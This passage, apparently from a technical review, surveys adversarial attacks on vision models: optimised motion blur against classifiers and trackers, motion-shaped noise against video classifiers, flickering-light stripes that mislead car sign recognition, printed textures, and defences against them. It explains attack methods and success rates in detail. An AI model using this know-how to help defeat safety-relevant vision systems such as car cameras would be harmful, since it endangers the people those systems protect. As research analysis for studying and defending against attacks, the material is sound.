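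The newer systems that researchers have attacked with optimised blur are trackers rather than image classifiers. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes an attack that uses gradients to tune blur from a simulated camera. Its method is also relevant to whether a real camera could produce ABBA's unequal weights.

### Equal weights and a moving camera

Guo and colleagues also ran ABBA with every weight fixed at 1/N, as in an ordinary exposure during steady motion. The attack could still adjust the paths of the object and background. Its success rate against Inception-v3 fell from 65.3% to 36.4%, barely above the 34.7% for Gaussian blur. On Inception-v4 it fell from 31.1% to 20.8%.

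The transfer function shows that an attacker who controls the weights can choose which patterns to remove, whereas one limited to equal weights can change only the path. A box blur of five pixels keeps 65% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 10 pixels and erases stripes that repeat every 5. If half the weight instead goes to the unshifted picture and half to a copy shifted by 5 pixels, the 10-pixel stripes disappear, because the light stripes of one copy fall on the dark stripes of the other. The 5-pixel stripes keep their full contrast. In their later attack on trackers, Guo and colleagues also found that the search progressed more slowly with fixed weights.

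A real camera can produce unequal kernel weights by moving at an uneven speed. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* simulates a picture that swings back and forth hundreds of times during one exposure. The picture slows down at each end of the swing, so the kernel is heaviest at both ends and lightest in the middle, even though every instant of the exposure contributes equally to the image. But the physics of the vibration fixes that shape, so an attacker could not use the vibration to set 15 weights independently.

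For their physical test, Guo and colleagues therefore kept the weights equal and gave the object and background the same shift, so that moving the camera could produce both. They used 70 cars in AirSim, a simulator that can position a virtual camera exactly. For each car, they chose a view that Inception-v3 classified correctly, calculated an adversarial shift, and used the distance to the car to convert it into a camera movement. They then took N pictures along the camera's path and averaged them.

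| Attack success rate (%) | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated picture | 97.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| Picture from the moving camera | 85.3 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 11.0 |

The moving camera usually fooled the model the attack was tuned for and seldom fooled the others. The paper's description suggests that the calculated pictures already had equal weights, so the weights probably don't explain most of the loss. A moving camera changes the perspective, shifts near things more than far ones and brings new scenery in at the edges, while the calculation only slides one flat picture. Details that happened to mislead all four classifiers in the calculated pictures may not have survived these changes.

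The 85.3% is also hard to interpret without a control. Guo and colleagues give no success rate for moving the camera the same distance in a random direction, so any heavy blur might have caused some of these errors.

The simulation also did not limit the camera's speed. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the attack requires a shift of 50 pixels on a car 10 metres away, the camera must travel half a metre while the shutter is open. At an exposure of 1/60 second, that is 30 metres a second. Turning the camera by about 3 degrees would be easier, but the test did not cover rotation.

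In a preliminary trial with a real phone, Guo and colleagues photographed a cup, calculated the shift, and moved the phone in that direction during a longer exposure. Inception-v3 misclassified the blurred photo. But they adjusted the distance by hand, and suggested that future tests could use a precise robot arm. They later added four more examples but gave no success rate.

### Is visible blur an adversarial example?

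The sharpest criticism of ABBA came in one of the four reviews of the paper that NeurIPS (2020) published. It argued that motion blur is a poor choice for an attack because people and software can notice it more easily than noise. The reviewer wrote that a blur detector could filter out heavily blurred pictures and ordinary deblurring could repair lightly blurred ones. The objection remained after the authors replied, but the conference accepted the paper.

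Guo and colleagues answered that cameras produce motion blur all the time, whereas adversarial noise hardly ever occurs in nature. They argued that a visible attack can therefore escape suspicion. They also reported that deblurring networks removed ordinary blur more easily than the blur made by ABBA. Another reviewer accepted most of this and thought the pictures natural enough to deceive a defender who was not expecting blur. However, the reviewer considered a single real-world example far too little to prove a physical threat. A third doubted that the blur was realistic, partly because it assumes steady motion.

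As evidence that the pictures look natural, Guo and colleagues used BRISQUE, an automatic score that compares a picture's statistics with those of undistorted photographs. Against the targeted model, ABBA's score stayed good as its success rate rose, while the scores of the noise attacks worsened. But when the pictures were tested on models they were not made to fool, the best noise attacks scored better than ABBA at higher success rates. BRISQUE also does not measure whether a person would find a picture suspicious.

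This dispute is partly about definitions. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input designed to make a model err. How visible the change may be depends on what the attacker wants. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a filmed television screen, so the attack only has to preserve the content. Other attackers need an input that looks genuine to a person who has never seen the original. ABBA could meet either condition and still fail the stricter test that nobody can tell the altered picture from the original.

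By this definition, ABBA's pictures are adversarial examples. The reviewer still identified a real difference between blur and noise, because blur removes some of the evidence for the correct answer. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) calls such changes directed attacks. One of its examples is motion blur on a flying bird, which makes the species harder to identify but does not change it. If the blur is so heavy that people cannot identify the bird either, the classifier's mistake no longer shows a weakness specific to the classifier.

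The difference also affects training. Clarysse and colleagues prove that with few examples, training a simple linear classifier against directed attacks can make it more vulnerable to those attacks. In their model, one feature separates the two classes by a gap r, and the attack can move an example by up to ε along that feature. Training on attacked examples shrinks the gap to r − 2ε (from 12 to 3 when ε = 4.5), so the classifier relies less on the useful feature and more on accidental ones. They found the same effect in image experiments with small datasets, but with larger datasets the training helped. ABBA's pictures may therefore still be useful as training data, provided there are enough of them.

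The proposal to detect blur is also plausible. *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026) presents a detector for faint motion blur, trained on simulated effects such as curved paths and rolling-shutter distortion. Its training blur imitates real motion, so it might miss ABBA's stranger combinations of weights. Gilmer and colleagues warn more generally that a detector has a clear advantage only if the attacker must commit to a method first. An adaptive attack could search for a blur that fools both the detector and the classifier.

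A system that uses a detector also needs a way to handle the flagged pictures. A website can reject a blurred upload and ask for another. But a car's camera produces blurred frames whenever the car turns quickly or drives at night, and discarding them all would leave the car without current images when the scene is changing fastest.

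## Adversarial blur in tracking and action recognition

A single photograph doesn't record motion, so ABBA has to invent the paths along which it blurs the object and the background. In a video, two neighbouring frames show how far and in which direction each part of the scene moved. An attacker can use this motion to blur a cyclist in the direction she is riding and leave the parked cars sharp.

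Guo and colleagues used motion blur to attack trackers in 2021. Their adversarial blur attack, ABA, alters frames in software before they reach the tracker. It needs only the current frame and the one before it, so it can work on live video.

### Building the blur from real motion

ABA treats the previous frame, P, as the start of an exposure and the current frame, C, as its end. It then fills in the pictures that the sensor would have received between them. A network called PWC-Net first estimates the optical flow U from P to C. If there are to be N pictures, counting both ends, ABA splits the flow into N − 1 sub-motions:

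Uᵢ = Wᵢ ⊙ U, where the shares W₁, W₂, … add up to 1 at every pixel

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and Wᵢ is the share of the displacement in step i. Equal shares of 1/(N − 1) give steady motion. A pixel moves faster in steps with a larger share.

To make picture i, ABA warps the previous frame forward along the steps already taken, warps the current frame back along the steps that remain, and averages the two:

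Iᵢ = ½ warp(P, U₁ + … + Uᵢ₋₁) + ½ warp(C, Uᵢ + … + U_N₋₁)

The published equation multiplies each sub-motion by its share a second time, which appears to be a mistake. Suppose an object moves steadily by 8 pixels and N is 5. For the middle picture, ABA moves the old copy of the object forward by 4 pixels and the new copy back by 4, so the two line up. The picture contains a faint double image where the flow estimate is wrong, because the copies don't line up there.

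The last step adds up the pictures with the accumulation weights Aᵢ:

blurred frame = Σᵢ Aᵢ ⊙ Iᵢ, where the weights also add up to 1 at every pixel

Guo and colleagues set N to 17. When every accumulation weight is 1/17 and every motion share is 1/16, the result is ordinary blur from steady motion. The blur is as long as the optical flow, which is the most a camera filming at that frame rate could produce.

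The attack tunes the shares and the weights, and can do so separately at each pixel. If a passing edge raises a pixel's brightness from 40 to 200 during the simulated exposure, the attacker can give that pixel any brightness in that range by shifting weight between early and late pictures, regardless of what the next pixel receives. Where nothing moves, all 17 pictures are the same, so no choice of weights changes the result. ABA's power therefore depends on how much motion and contrast there is in the scene.

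### Drawing the tracker to the background

A tracker of the kind ABA attacks gives every position in its search area a score for how well it matches the object, and takes the highest score as the object's location. These scores form a response map. ABA looks at the map for the unaltered frame, ignores the region around the object, and finds the best-scoring position in what remains. This might be another cyclist in similar clothes. ABA then defines a target map Y*, with 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, and searches for

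the shares W and weights A that minimise J(φ(blurred frame), Y*)

Here φ is the tracker's model and J measures the distance between two maps. For trackers that classify each position as object or background, J is the cross-entropy loss and the other positions in Y* are set to −1. Targeting the strongest rival is sensible because that position needs the smallest change to overtake the real object.

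Guo and colleagues built two versions. The iterative one, OP-ABA, calculates the gradient of J and adjusts the shares and weights ten times for each frame it attacks. This is slow, so it attacks only every fifth frame.

The one-step version, OS-ABA, replaces the search with a network, JAMANet, that predicts the shares and weights directly. The network receives the 17 pictures for steady motion and outputs corrections to the equal shares and equal weights. Its training loss is

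L = J + λ Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − 1/N‖, with λ = 0.001

The second term penalises accumulation weights that differ from those of a normal shutter, but does not penalise uneven motion. Training used eight pairs of frames from each video in GOT-10K, a collection of more than 10,000 videos, and took about nine hours on one graphics card. Training requires a tracker's gradients, but running the finished network does not.

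The tracker, SiamRPN++, ran at 70 frames a second on its own. The iterative attack took 662 milliseconds for each frame it blurred, which slowed tracking to 6.8 frames a second even though it blurred only one frame in five. The one-step attack took 43 milliseconds a frame and allowed 17.6 frames a second. Video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, so neither attack could run in real time on 2021 hardware. A current graphics card would probably make the one-step attack fast enough.

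### Chosen blur compared with ordinary blur

The tracker SiamRPN++ compares each new frame with a template of the object from the first frame. Guo and colleagues tested it on OTB100, a standard set of tracking videos, and switched off parts of the attack in turn. Precision is the percentage of frames in which the tracker places the object's centre close to its true centre, usually within 20 pixels. The overlap score, which tracking papers call the success rate, measures how closely the predicted boxes match the correct ones.

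| Blur | Precision | Points lost | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | – | 66.5 |
| Ordinary | 86.2 | 1.6 | 65.3 |
| Iterative, motion shares only | 67.6 | 20.2 | 51.5 |
| Iterative, accumulation weights only | 53.4 | 34.4 | 40.9 |
| Iterative, both | 46.1 | 41.7 | 35.3 |
| One-step, motion shares only | 80.8 | 7.0 | 61.0 |
| One-step, accumulation weights only | 58.3 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
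| One-step, both | 55.3 | 32.5 | 38.4 |

The second row is the control that ABBA's moving-camera test lacked. Ordinary blur of the same length, built from the same optical flow, lowered the precision of Guo and colleagues' tracker by 1.6 points, while the iterative attack lowered it by 41.7. Almost all of the loss in this test therefore came from tuning the blur to mislead the tracker.

The iterative attack does so much damage while altering only one frame in five probably because a tracker searches only the area around its last estimate. After one bad frame, that area may be centred on the rival, and the object may be entirely outside it in the next frame, even though that frame is sharp.

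The iterative attack still works when the tracker is restarted each time it loses the object. The protocol for VOT2018, another set of videos, restarts trackers this way and uses a combined score for accuracy and how seldom they lose the object. The attack cut SiamRPN++'s score from 0.415 to 0.040. On LaSOT, a larger and harder collection, precision fell from 49.0 to 20.3.

### What a normal shutter allows

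The accumulation weights contribute most to the attack, but they are also its least realistic part, since a normal shutter weights every instant of the exposure equally. An attacker can vary the weights, or set them separately for each pixel, only by editing the frames.

The motion shares are more physically realistic, because real objects and cameras move at uneven speeds. Tuning only these shares in the iterative version still lowered SiamRPN++'s score by 20.2 points, about twelve times the loss from ordinary blur.

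The 20.2-point loss is probably also too high for real motion. ABA chooses the shares pixel by pixel, so two neighbouring points on a car door can accelerate at different moments, which can't happen on a rigid door. For a real object moving along the same path, the worst loss should lie between 1.6 and 20.2 points. Shaking the camera could also change the path, whereas ABA keeps the path given by the optical flow.

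The losses from the two parts add up to 54.6 points, well above the 41.7 for the full attack. This is expected because their effects partly overlap. Lingering at one position has the same effect on the blurred frame as giving that position more weight.

The settings of the iterative search raise further doubt about how much the smear itself matters. Each of the ten rounds changes an accumulation weight by 0.0002, so if the search starts from equal weights of 1/17 (about 0.059), no weight can move more than 0.002 from that value. Even if eight weights rise by this amount and eight fall, the pixel changes by at most 8 × 0.002 = 1.6% of the gap between its brightest and darkest instants. That is at most about 4 levels on the scale of 0 to 255, which is a typical limit for adversarial noise.

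By this calculation, the weights-only attack is ordinary blur plus a faint, carefully chosen pattern, so defences against noise may work better on it than they did on ABBA. However, Guo and colleagues mention visible artefacts once the weights vary. Such small changes seem unlikely to cause these, so the published settings may be incomplete.

By the same arithmetic, the changes to the motion shares look fairly mild. With ten steps of 0.002 around 1/16, a pixel's speed can vary by up to about a third from its average. Many real objects change speed by that much, but not in a different pattern at every pixel.

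### Other trackers

To test whether the attack transfers, Guo and colleagues made blurred frames to attack SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 feature network, then tested them on other trackers. The table gives the points of precision lost on OTB100. CSA and SPARK are earlier attacks that add noise. The last row shows results for the iterative attack with access to the gradients of the tracker under test.

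| Attack | SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | DiMP (ResNet-50) | DiMP (ResNet-18) | KYS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, transferred | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| SPARK, transferred | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Iterative ABA, transferred | 2.5 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| One-step ABA, transferred | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Iterative ABA, white-box | 49.6 | 30.9 | 37.3 | 18.8 |

Transferred blur never lowered a tracker's score by more than 12.3 points, a larger drop than the noise attacks caused but far smaller than in the white-box results. Guo and colleagues give no figures for ordinary blur on these four trackers. Ordinary blur may well lower their scores by a few points, in which case optimisation accounts for less than the full drop in the table. The one-step attack blurs every frame, while the iterative attack blurs every fifth, which may be why the one-step attack transfers better to DiMP and KYS.

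In the first column, the one-step attack lowered SiamRPN++'s score by 32.5 points with ResNet-50 but by only 0.2 with the smaller MobileNetV2. DiMP, which works quite differently but also uses a ResNet feature network, lost more than 10 points. The blur may thus exploit the feature network more than the tracking method. However, DiMP updates its model of the object from past frames, whereas SiamRPN++ keeps its first template. DiMP's loss may therefore come instead from blurred frames that continue to affect its tracking after they have passed.

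KYS was the most robust of the four trackers against a white-box attack. It considers how earlier frames relate to the current one, which may help it distinguish the object from a distractor that has only just begun to score highly. Larger feature networks also helped a little. DiMP lost fewer points with ResNet-50 than with ResNet-18, and SiamRPN++ lost fewer with ResNet-50 than with MobileNetV2.

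A tracker can also recover by searching the whole frame for a lost object, as one long-term version of DiMP does. Transferred blur lowered its performance by 4.6 points, compared with 6.6 for the standard version. The difference is small, but so were both drops, and Guo and colleagues suggest global search as a possible defence.

Lower scores on BRISQUE, the automatic naturalness measure also used in the tests of ABBA, indicate more natural images. The original frames averaged 20.2, iterative ABA 21.4, one-step ABA 22.9, SPARK 24.8 and CSA 33.6. However, Guo and colleagues found that the one-step frames looked more realistic than the iterative ones, the reverse of their BRISQUE ranking.

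All these trackers date from 2020 or earlier. Newer ones use transformers, and there appear to be no published results for ABA against them. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (2024), however, describes a white-box attack that brought the scores of two transformer trackers, MixFormer and ROMTrack, to nearly zero. The paper compares this attack with three other white-box attacks but not with ABA. *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (2024) ran four attacks on seven trackers and found that a stronger perturbation does not necessarily make tracking worse. The closest successor to ABA is *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, which tunes simulated acoustic blur against trackers that follow many objects at once.

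### Changing the label of an action

One badly blurred frame matters less in action recognition than in tracking, because the recogniser can use the rest of the clip. An attacker therefore does best to coordinate the blur across many frames. If the clip is stored, the attacker has plenty of time to do this because the attack does not have to run in real time.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video Motion Blur Attack via Grad-Weighted and Discrete-Fusion Based Perturbation Generation*, use motion blur to attack action recognition. They aim to combine two familiar approaches, changing the whole picture slightly and changing one patch of it heavily. Their first method, the Grad-Weighted One-step Motion Blur Attack, starts with motion blur that fits the movement in the video. It then uses gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the model's error, to decide where to add the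 blur and how much to mix in.

A simple mixture shows why the choice of pixels matters. Let x be the sharp frame, b the blurred one, and M a mask with values from 0 to 1:

mixed frame = x + M ⊙ (b − x)

If g(u) is the gradient of the loss at pixel u, then for small changes the loss rises by about

Σᵤ M(u) g(u) [b(u) − x(u)]

Blur determines whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, and that change may help or hurt the model. Suppose blur brightens one pixel by 20 levels and darkens another by 20, and each level of added brightness raises the loss by 0.01 at the first pixel and 0.03 at the second. Blurring both pixels changes the loss by 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which helps the model, while blurring only the first raises the loss by 0.2. Ordinary blur contains many changes of both kinds, and an attacker can use a gradient map to find the harmful ones.

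A mask makes the blur less realistic because it can leave sharp and blurred pixels side by side on the same moving arm. Wu and colleagues' second method, the Discrete-Fusion Progressive Motion Blur Attack, is meant to look more natural and succeed more often. It breaks the motion blur into separate, more realistic blurs and merges them into the video step by step. A further component, Aggressive Motion Blur Generation, uses the context of the video to produce blur that still looks natural but has a stronger effect on the recogniser.

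Wu and colleagues tested the methods on HMDB-51 and UCF-101, two collections of short clips with 51 and 101 classes of human action, and found that they worked and outperformed competing attacks. Both collections are old, and many classes in UCF-101, such as surfing and billiards, are easy to guess from the setting. To fool a recogniser on such classes, blur has to disrupt appearance cues as well as motion cues. The results are therefore less informative about pairs like opening and closing a door, where the label depends on the motion.

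They also ran the attacked clips through a mainstream denoising defence and a deblurring model, and report that the attacks remained effective. The denoising result agrees with ABBA's. The deblurring result is less obvious, because such a model is designed to remove blur. One plausible reason is that deblurring networks learn from realistic blur, which a mask chosen from gradients does not produce. A network trained on the attack's own blur might do better.

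### Video-language models

Nobody appears to have published an attack that optimises motion blur against a video-language model. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2026) and *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) attack such models through their use of motion, but they add perturbations to the frames instead of blurring them.

Existing benchmarks test motion blur and adversarial noise separately. *INFACT* tests 14 video-language models with blur that was not optimised to cause errors, and with adversarial noise made for three visual encoders and transferred to the rest. It measures the resist rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly on the clean clip that the model still answers correctly on the altered one. A model that gets 80 questions right at first and 60 of those right after the blur has a resist rate of 75%. The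 models were generally less stable under misleading evidence, which includes the adversarial noise, than under plain loss of quality, which includes the blur. Misleading evidence also includes false subtitles, so the noise may not be the main cause of the difference.

In principle, ABA's equations would carry over to a model with open weights. The attacker would replace the response map with the probability of the correct answer and tune the same shares and weights. However, video-language models usually process only a sample of frames. If the iterative attack blurred every fifth frame and a model sampled 32 frames at regular or random intervals, about six would be blurred on average. *FeatureFool* (2025), an attack that doesn't use blur, avoids this problem by perturbing every frame.

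An adversarial blur attack might also work mainly by changing how the frames look. On INFACT's questions about world knowledge, many open models gave the same answers when the frames were shuffled or reversed, so a blur that only disguised the order or speed of events would not change those answers.

A fair test would need a control that uses ordinary blur following the scene's motion. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* already includes a suitable method, which uses motion vectors between frames to blur fast-moving regions more heavily, each along its own direction of motion, and leaves still areas mostly unchanged. This resembles ABA without the optimisation.

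An attacker could also combine blur with another attack, but the two may interfere with each other. Xia and colleagues found that severe blur made the printed textures they used against video models less effective, because it smoothed away the fine detail the textures relied on.

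## Attacks that exploit motion without blurring

A blur attack can only mix light that is already in the scene, so it can't put a pattern on a blank wall. Other attacks add something new to the video, such as faint noise, flickering light or a printed texture, and use motion or timing to make it more effective. Most of these additions leave the detail of the original scene in place, so defences against them try to remove the addition rather than restore lost detail.

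### Noise shaped by the video's own motion

A black-box attacker has to estimate gradients from the model's outputs, usually by adding a random pattern to the input and checking whether the score rises or falls. This is slow for video because a clip of 16 colour frames, each 112 pixels square, contains 602,112 values, and most random patterns hardly affect the score.

In *Motion-Excited Sampler*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reduced the number of queries their attack needed by giving the same noise to pixels that move alike. The attack takes motion vectors from the compressed video file, or calculates optical flow, and uses each pixel's motion as coordinates to look up a value in an array of random noise. A pixel with motion (4, 5) receives the value at position (4, 5). All the still pixels in a frame therefore share one value, while the pixels of a swinging arm get others. The motion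 maps come from randomly chosen 12-frame intervals of the clip, so they only loosely match the movement in any particular frame.

The attack then tests this noise, r, in both directions:

Δ = [L(x + ε(g − δr)) − L(x + ε(g + δr))] / (δε) · r

Here x is the video, L is the model's certainty about the correct label, g is the current estimate of the gradient, and δ and ε are small constants. The attack subtracts a fraction of Δ from g, then changes every pixel's value by a small step in the direction that should lower L. No pixel's value may differ from the original by more than 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels. Each round takes three queries, two for the comparison and one to check whether the label has changed. The attacker needs the model's scores, not just its labels.

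The attack succeeded 99.0% of the time against I3D, a three-dimensional convolutional network, on Kinetics-400, and averaged 2,717 queries per video. An image attack adapted to video had the same success rate but averaged 3,697 queries. On Something-Something v2, both attacks always succeeded, but the first averaged 592 queries and the adapted image attack 968.

In a further test on a smaller set of Kinetics-400 videos, the attack needed fewer queries when its noise followed the video's real motion. It took 3,089 queries with this motion-shaped noise and 8,258 with the same random noise copied to every frame. With two fake motion maps, which marked the right pixels as moving but gave them invented motions, it took 8,610 and 10,250.

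Real motion also cut the number of queries from 8,392 to 2,494 against TSN2D, which analyses frames separately and then combines the results. Such a network makes little use of movement, so the benefit probably comes largely from treating the pixels of one object as a group. But the noise does disrupt motion estimates. On Something-Something v2, a classifier that uses only optical flow was 40.59% accurate on the original videos and 12.35% on the attacked ones, although Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had not optimised the noise against it.

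### Sliding and zooming one frame of noise

The video's own motion may not be the best motion for the noise, so *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with simple shifts and zooms. Its attack, Geo-TRAP, draws a single frame of random noise and makes a shifted and zoomed copy for each frame of the clip. Each copy needs three numbers, one for the zoom and two for the shift. For the 16-frame clip above, each random pattern therefore has 37,632 noise values and 48 geometric values, instead of 602,112 noise values. Geo-TRAP then estimates the gradient as the motion-excited sampler does, with the same access to the model's scores.

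The table gives the average number of queries for untargeted attacks, with success rates in brackets. Jester is a collection of 27 hand gestures that look alike except for their movement. SlowFast and TPN are video classifiers.

| Attack | SlowFast, Jester | TPN, Jester | SlowFast, UCF-101 | TPN, UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-excited sampler | 1,906 (100%) | 6,269 (91.3%) | 4,673 (97.2%) | 20,369 (75.8%) |
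| Geo-TRAP | 521 (100%) | 3,315 (92.4%) | 1,547 (98.8%) | 17,716 (76.1%) |

Geo-TRAP saved many queries against SlowFast but few against TPN on UCF-101, where about a quarter of the attacks failed with either method. Adding rotation and skew made the search slower. Li and colleagues suggest that shifts and zooms are enough to disrupt the motion in a video, and that adding other transformations only enlarges the search.

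These query counts are now mostly of historical interest. *FeatureFool* sends no queries to the model it attacks. It uses optical flow only to find the frame with the most motion in a separate video, extracts a pattern from that frame with a publicly available network, and adds the pattern to every frame of the target video. It fooled two older classifiers, C3D and I3D, in 70% to 74% of cases, a lower success rate than the query attacks usually achieve. Its changes are also larger. On UCF-101, the reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 9 brightness levels per pixel, more than the motion-excited sampler's maximum.

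### Flickering light and the rolling shutter

A rolling shutter exposes the rows of a frame one after another, so a flickering lamp gives the rows different amounts of light and produces horizontal stripes in the image. The stripes appear even if nothing in the scene moves, and people see only a steady light if the lamp flickers more than roughly 90 times a second.

In 2021, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, in *Invisible Perturbations*, used such stripes to fool an image classifier. The brightness of a pixel in row y is

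ambient part + lamp part × g(y), where g(y) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt over the exposure of row y

The signal f(t) is the lamp's brightness at instant t, from 0 to 1, and T is the exposure time. The camera averages the light over the exposure, as it does in motion blur, except that here the light changes instead of the position of the picture. The attack is white-box and uses the classifier's gradients to design f(t). Because the attacker doesn't know when the camera will start a frame, the signal has to work at many time offsets.

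In a physical test, the classifier ResNet-101 labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of photos taken from various angles with an exposure of 1/2000 second. The attacker's choice of labels is limited because the lamp can produce only stripes. In simulation, the attack got a rifle classified as a bow in 76% of cases but as binoculars in only 35%.

Long exposures defeat the attack. It worked well at exposures of 1/750 second or shorter and stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 second. The phone in the test read a new row about every 10 microseconds, so an exposure of 1/2000 second spans 50 rows and one of 1/250 second spans 400. Stripes much narrower than the span of the exposure fade into one another. A flicker that repeats exactly once per exposure leaves no stripes, just as a 5-pixel blur erases a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels.

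Guo, Wu and colleagues (*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024) built GhostStripe to keep the stripes in place on a traffic sign as a car approaches, because misreading a single frame would hardly affect a car that checks the sign over many frames. GhostStripe matches the lamp's cycle to the camera's frame rate, tracks the car, and stretches the light signal as the sign grows in the image. The attacker needs the camera's specifications and at least a working copy of the recognition software. To choose which wrong label the software gives, the attacker also needs access to the car to clip a sensor to the camera's power wire.

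Guo, Wu and colleagues tested the GhostStripe light attack by driving past a stop sign at about 10 km/h with a camera from the reference design of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The version that needs no access to the car caused errors in 81.5% of frames on average when its designers knew the recognition network's internals, and in 73.4% when they did not. The version that uses a sensor attached to the car made the network classify the sign as "priority road" in 83.2% and 82.4% of frames, respectively. An earlier light attack without GhostStripe's timing control caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the wrong label kept changing, which a driving system could detect as a fault. The tests covered only sign recognition, so it is unknown whether a car would have failed to stop.

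GhostStripe needs exposures shorter than about 1/500 second to work at a distance. Car cameras often use such exposures to avoid motion blur, which helps the attacker. A sign crossing the image at 1,000 pixels a second blurs by 1 pixel at an exposure of 1/1000 second and by 4 pixels at 1/250 second, the exposure at which the targeted attack failed completely. A sensor that exposes all rows at once would avoid the choice between blur and vulnerability to this attack, but it costs more. Guo, Wu and colleagues also suggest exposing the rows in random order or checking signs against a map.

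Besides row timing, attackers can exploit the way many cameras merge exposures of different lengths to show both bright and dark areas. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed a pulsed light at such cameras so that some exposures received much more light than others. The attacker needs a clear line of sight but no access to the camera or knowledge of the recognition model. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro became extremely dark, as did 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera. The attack hides the scene instead of steering a model towards a chosen label. Rejecting the inconsistent exposure before merging is a promising defence, and it caught all 756 corrupted exposures in a three-exposure night-time test. Domeke and colleagues ran that test in their own software, not inside a commercial camera.

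### Printed textures on moving objects

Motion is at first an obstacle for a printed texture, because the attacker fixes the pattern in advance but can't control how the object turns, how far away it is or whether a hand covers it. Xia and colleagues addressed this with TARA, a white-box attack that optimises one texture over many clips. In each frame, a perspective mapping places the texture on a flat surface of the object, and a mask hides any parts that are covered.

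Different clips require conflicting changes to the texture, so TARA first makes the model's features for all the attacked clips resemble one another and differ from those of the clean clips. It then adjusts the texture to lower the probability of the correct answer.

The texture succeeded on 41.1% of held-out clips from kitchen videos in which a model must predict the next action, averaged over three models, compared with 4.4% for a black patch. When Xia and colleagues optimised the texture at a fixed place in the image, ignoring the object's movement, the rate fell to 6.6%, so almost all of the effect depended on optimising it with motion. When they printed the texture, attached it to real objects and filmed them, it succeeded against V-JEPA 2 on 32.1% of clips for action prediction and 28.2% for action recognition.

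Severe blur weakened these textures most on the kitchen videos. Xia and colleagues describe the distortion only as blur, so they may not have tested a directional smear, which would spare any stripes in the texture that run along the direction of motion. Still, blur can hinder an attacker, as when a long exposure smooths out rolling-shutter stripes.

Blurring every clip to weaken a printed adversarial texture would also remove detail that the recogniser needs. If a camera's blur has already weakened the texture, deblurring the frame may restore it along with everything else.

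### Defences built for added noise

Adversarial noise often corrupts optical flow even when the attacker aims only at the final label. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion*, turned this side effect into a defence. In a clean video, moving the pixels of one frame along the estimated flow should nearly reproduce its neighbour. The defence measures how far this fails:

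loss = Σₜ |warp(Iₜ₊₁) − Iₜ| + a penalty for uneven flow

Iₜ is frame t, and the warp moves the next frame back onto it. Before classification, the defence adjusts the video in 20 small steps to reduce the loss, changing no pixel by more than 12 brightness levels. The defence needs no labels or retraining.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a classifier that uses only optical flow. PGD is a standard white-box noise attack, limited here to 8 or 16 levels per pixel. AutoAttack is a stronger one, limited to 8.

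| Input | UCF-101 | UCF-101, defended | HMDB-51 | HMDB-51, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.6 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| PGD, 8 levels | 10.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 53.9 |
| PGD, 16 levels | 6.2 | 54.5 | 5.2 | 40.8 |
| AutoAttack | 2.4 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 57.9 |

These attackers did not know about the defence. Zhang, Mao and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks on 200 UCF-101 clips. The most effective one applied the full defence but calculated gradients as if the defence had left the video unchanged. Accuracy fell to 20.5%, or 25.5% when the defence also compared frames in reverse order and over longer gaps. That is still about 15 points above the undefended model under ordinary PGD, but most of the defence's gain had disappeared. The classifier relies entirely on flow, which may also have made it unusually responsive to a defence that repairs flow.

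*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead cleans the video with a diffusion model, a network that generates video by removing noise step by step. VideoPure compresses the clip and adds noise to cover the attacker's pattern. The model predicts this noise from the first frame and carries it through the clip, because random noise would destroy more of the video's structure. The model then removes the noise in stages, with corrections that keep the frames consistent over time. The recogniser classifies the result of every stage, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

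This method also works without retraining the recogniser. Jiang and colleagues report that it defended better overall than other purification methods, including against adaptive attacks designed for diffusion models.

Neither defence was tested on blur. The motion-consistency defence was tested on added noise and flickering colour, and VideoPure only on added noise. There is good reason to doubt that these results would carry over to blur.

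If a scene slides steadily and every frame has the same blur, each frame is a shifted copy of the last. However much detail is missing, the motion-consistency loss is then close to zero, so the defence has nothing to correct. Blurring only every fifth frame, as the iterative version of ABA does, would create a mismatch. But blur can change the pixels beside a sharp edge by far more than the 12 levels the defence allows. The defence could also reduce the mismatch by softening the sharp frames.

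VideoPure has a different problem, because its added noise can cover a faint pattern, but blur is part of the visible structure that the method is meant to preserve. The diffusion model might still sharpen the blur, but with invented detail that may not match the scene.

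## Blur forced on a camera by sound

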